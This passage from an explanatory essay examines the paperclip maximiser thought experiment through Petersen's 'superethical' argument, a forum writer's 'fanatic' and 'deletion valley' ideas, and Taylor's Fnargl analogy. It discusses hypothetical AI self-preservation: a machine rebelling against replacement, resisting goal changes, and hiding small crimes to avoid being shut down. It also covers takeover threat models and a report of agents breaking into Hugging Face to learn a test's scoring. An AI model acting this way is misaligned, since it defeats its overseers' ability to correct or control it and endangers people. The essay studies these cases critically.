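where x is the paperclip maximiser's share. The product is largest when x is 40. Each machine then gets 30 tonnes more than it would by fighting, and they have a rule that both can accept. But they still don't share a final goal, and the rule depends on their relative strength. If the staple maximiser could seize 90 tonnes and leave its rival with none, the solution would give the paperclip maximiser only 5. If it could seize all 100, it would have no reason to bargain. Philosophers who try to derive morality from bargaining also struggle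 to find principles that are both attractive and the only rational choice.

Moral views seem to have grown more alike over history, and some philosophers cite this as support for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that a general tendency of this kind isn't enough to support realism, because people can come to agree without good reasons. For instance, a moral view may spread because those who held it conquered their neighbours. One forum participant compared moral realists to people who believed in physical facts before the Enlightenment, when physical theories were confused and nobody had a clear account of evidence. This is a fair reason not to take present disagreement as proof that no moral facts exist. But even if a paperclip maximiser discovered such facts, they might not change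 what it wanted.

Designers could instead try to give a machine human values. In an argument with Tyler about discounting, another participant proposed that a machine's basic aim should be to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. The machine would then adopt human discount rates and adjust them if people began to live longer. Tyler thought it foolish to copy human limitations into machines. He said that if a weather service's computer forecasts three months ahead, nobody should make it more short-sighted to better reflect human values.

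### Petersen's ethical paperclip maximiser

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that even a paperclip maximiser might reason its way to ethics. He first argues that its goal is less simple than it looks. It is unclear, for example, whether a staple counts as a paperclip, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one so flimsy that it would snap on first use. If a clip must have some chance of being useful, the machine can't turn all the world's paper and people into clips. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

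It is hard to see how an agent could learn a final goal. If it judges the goal by some further standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal. Without one, it is only changing its goal at random. Petersen suggests that the agent can look for coherence among its beliefs and desires, a standard too formal to count as a goal. For example, an agent that finds its goal both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres has to resolve the conflict somehow.

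Coherence also has to hold over time. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman, Hortense, who never cares about pain on future Tuesdays, though she minds it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel on the day, so she may have to hire thugs to carry her there. Like an agent that discounts hyperbolically, she makes plans that her later self will want to undo, whereas a coherent agent would cooperate with its later selves.

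For software that can copy itself, Petersen sees no sharp line between a later self and a descendant with the same goal. He extends this connection back to the machine's makers, who aimed it at their goals just as it aims its successors at its own. What the makers wanted, presumably useful paperclips, is therefore at least relevant to working out what its own goal is. Their goals also connect with other people's, so the machine would end up looking for coherence among everybody's goals. Petersen thinks this search is plausibly ethical reasoning.

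The backward step is the weakest. A paperclip maximiser has a reason to keep its successors loyal, because they will make more clips, but it gains no clips by adopting its predecessors' goals. Petersen could answer that the machine is still finding out what its goal is and needs evidence from somewhere. But it would treat its makers' intentions as evidence only if they had built it to do so, which is much of what designers are already trying to do. Coherence alone doesn't make an agent ethical either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thought that a perfectly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering.

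Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because his argument needs several plausible claims all to be true. Six independent claims that are each 82 per cent likely, for example, have about a 30 per cent chance of all being true. He also accepts that his argument wouldn't apply, and humans would be in serious trouble, if programmers could define a paperclip exactly by its alloy, shape and size, and if a goal as simple as maximising the number of paperclips were enough to produce a superintelligence.

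### Fanatics and ordinary maximisers

One forum writer calls a machine fanatical if it will do anything to maximise one fixed number. He accepts that such machines are possible but doubts that AI development will produce many of them. He assumes that AI will improve fairly slowly and that taking over the world is hard.

In his main example, a machine makes red paint and learns that a new version will replace it and make blue paint. A fanatic can't accept this, because it would end its hope of filling the universe with red paint. It rebels however poor its chances are, and its makers probably catch and delete it. A machine without a fixed goal accepts the upgrade, so its line continues. Fanatics also waste time. A fanatic asked for the best colour for a shopfront might spend a year finding a shade 2 per cent more appealing than the one an ordinary machine found in a few days.

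The writer calls the gap between small, hidden crimes and world conquest "deletion valley". A machine may benefit from doing a little harm in secret, but if it openly kills a hundred people, its makers will shut it down. He expects machines that develop under this pressure to learn a rule against killing, which is simpler than a rule that allows killing only when the machine can kill everybody. But a rule against doing anything that leads to deletion is also simple, and it would stop protecting people once nobody could delete the machine.

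Premature rebellions help only if developers learn from them. Suppose each fanatic has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The first few would almost certainly fail and serve as warnings. If developers kept building them until a thousand had rebelled, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent. The writer himself describes ways people might reward the wrong behaviour. An army could train a machine for conquest, a company could overlook its machine's crimes because they raised the share price, or someone worried about dangerous AI could build a fanatic to prevent it.

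His argument bears on the paperclip maximiser as a prediction, but it doesn't affect what the example proves. It also doesn't show that machines without a fixed goal are safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did real harm, apparently to find out how a test's scoring program worked.

Taylor has argued, by contrast, that processes resembling paperclip maximisers are already common, although none is superintelligent. She borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Mencius Moldbug about Fnargl, an alien who rules the Earth for a thousand years and wants only to leave with as much gold as possible. Nobody can hurt him, and he can kill anyone by snapping his fingers. Forcing everyone to work in gold mines would leave nobody to make the food and tools that miners need, so he gets more gold by letting people run a normal economy with fair courts and predictable taxes, collected in gold.

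Taylor sees something similar in Bitcoin, sport, number theory and speedrunning, the hobby of finishing video games as fast as possible. Each rewards a result that has little to do with most human values. A single measurable standard makes it easier for people to coordinate and compare options, and these pursuits often produce useful things along the way, such as faster computers and encryption.

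Taylor's examples support only the claim that one simple standard can organise the efforts of people who have many other goals. The people involved aren't strictly single-goal agents. A speedrunner also wants food, friends and sleep, and one reader objected that many people speedrun for fun. Taylor herself says that the good effects of these activities depend on the goal requiring human help. A superintelligence that could get its gold or paperclips without that help would have a reason to limit what humans could do, since they would compete with it for resources.

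### Testing the idealisation

Many useful models contain false assumptions. A calculation that ignores air resistance correctly predicts that a hammer dropped from five metres will land after about a second, but it fails for a feather. One can test such a model by making the false assumption more realistic and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The paperclip maximiser is assumed to have a single goal, never change it and not discount the future, and the conclusions people draw from it depend on these assumptions to different degrees.

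| Conclusion | Does it need a single goal? | Does it need a fixed goal? | Does it need zero discounting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence doesn't guarantee human values | No | No, unless all goals drift towards human ones | No |
| A very powerful agent would leave humans nothing | No, but some agents with other goals would spare them | Only until the takeover is complete | No, if it can take over quickly |
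| It would resist a change of goal | No | It must care about its present goal | No, but a high rate limits what it will give up |
| It would gather resources for ages before using them | No | It must expect to keep its goal | No, but its rate must stay below its growth rate |

Adding staples as a second goal makes no difference to humans, but adding even a slight concern for humans can make an enormous difference, depending on how the agent values each extra clip. Suppose it gives human welfare 1 per cent of the weight and paperclips 99 per cent. If a tonne of steel always adds the same amount to either total, it uses everything for clips. If the value it gets from each goal rises with the logarithm of the resources used, it devotes 1 per cent of its resources to humans. If it controlled the Sun's entire output, that share would be more than 20 million times the sunlight that reaches the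 Earth.

The assumption of a fixed goal mainly affects how patient the agent is. Yudkowsky reasons that the machine won't revise its goal because that would lead to fewer paperclips. But if it expected a 1 per cent chance each year of losing its goal by accident, it would discount future clips by an extra 1 per cent a year and so start making them sooner. Humans would be safer only if its goal was likely to change in their favour before it had done irreversible damage.

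Discounting can make an agent more or less dangerous. A high discount rate deters a machine from a slow takeover but not a quick one, and it can also lead an agent to break a peaceful arrangement. Suppose taxes stayed constant and Fnargl could wreck the economy at any time to seize gold worth 20 years' taxes. If he didn't discount, he would tax people for the full thousand years and loot them just before he left. If he discounted at more than 5 per cent a year, he would loot them on the day he arrived.
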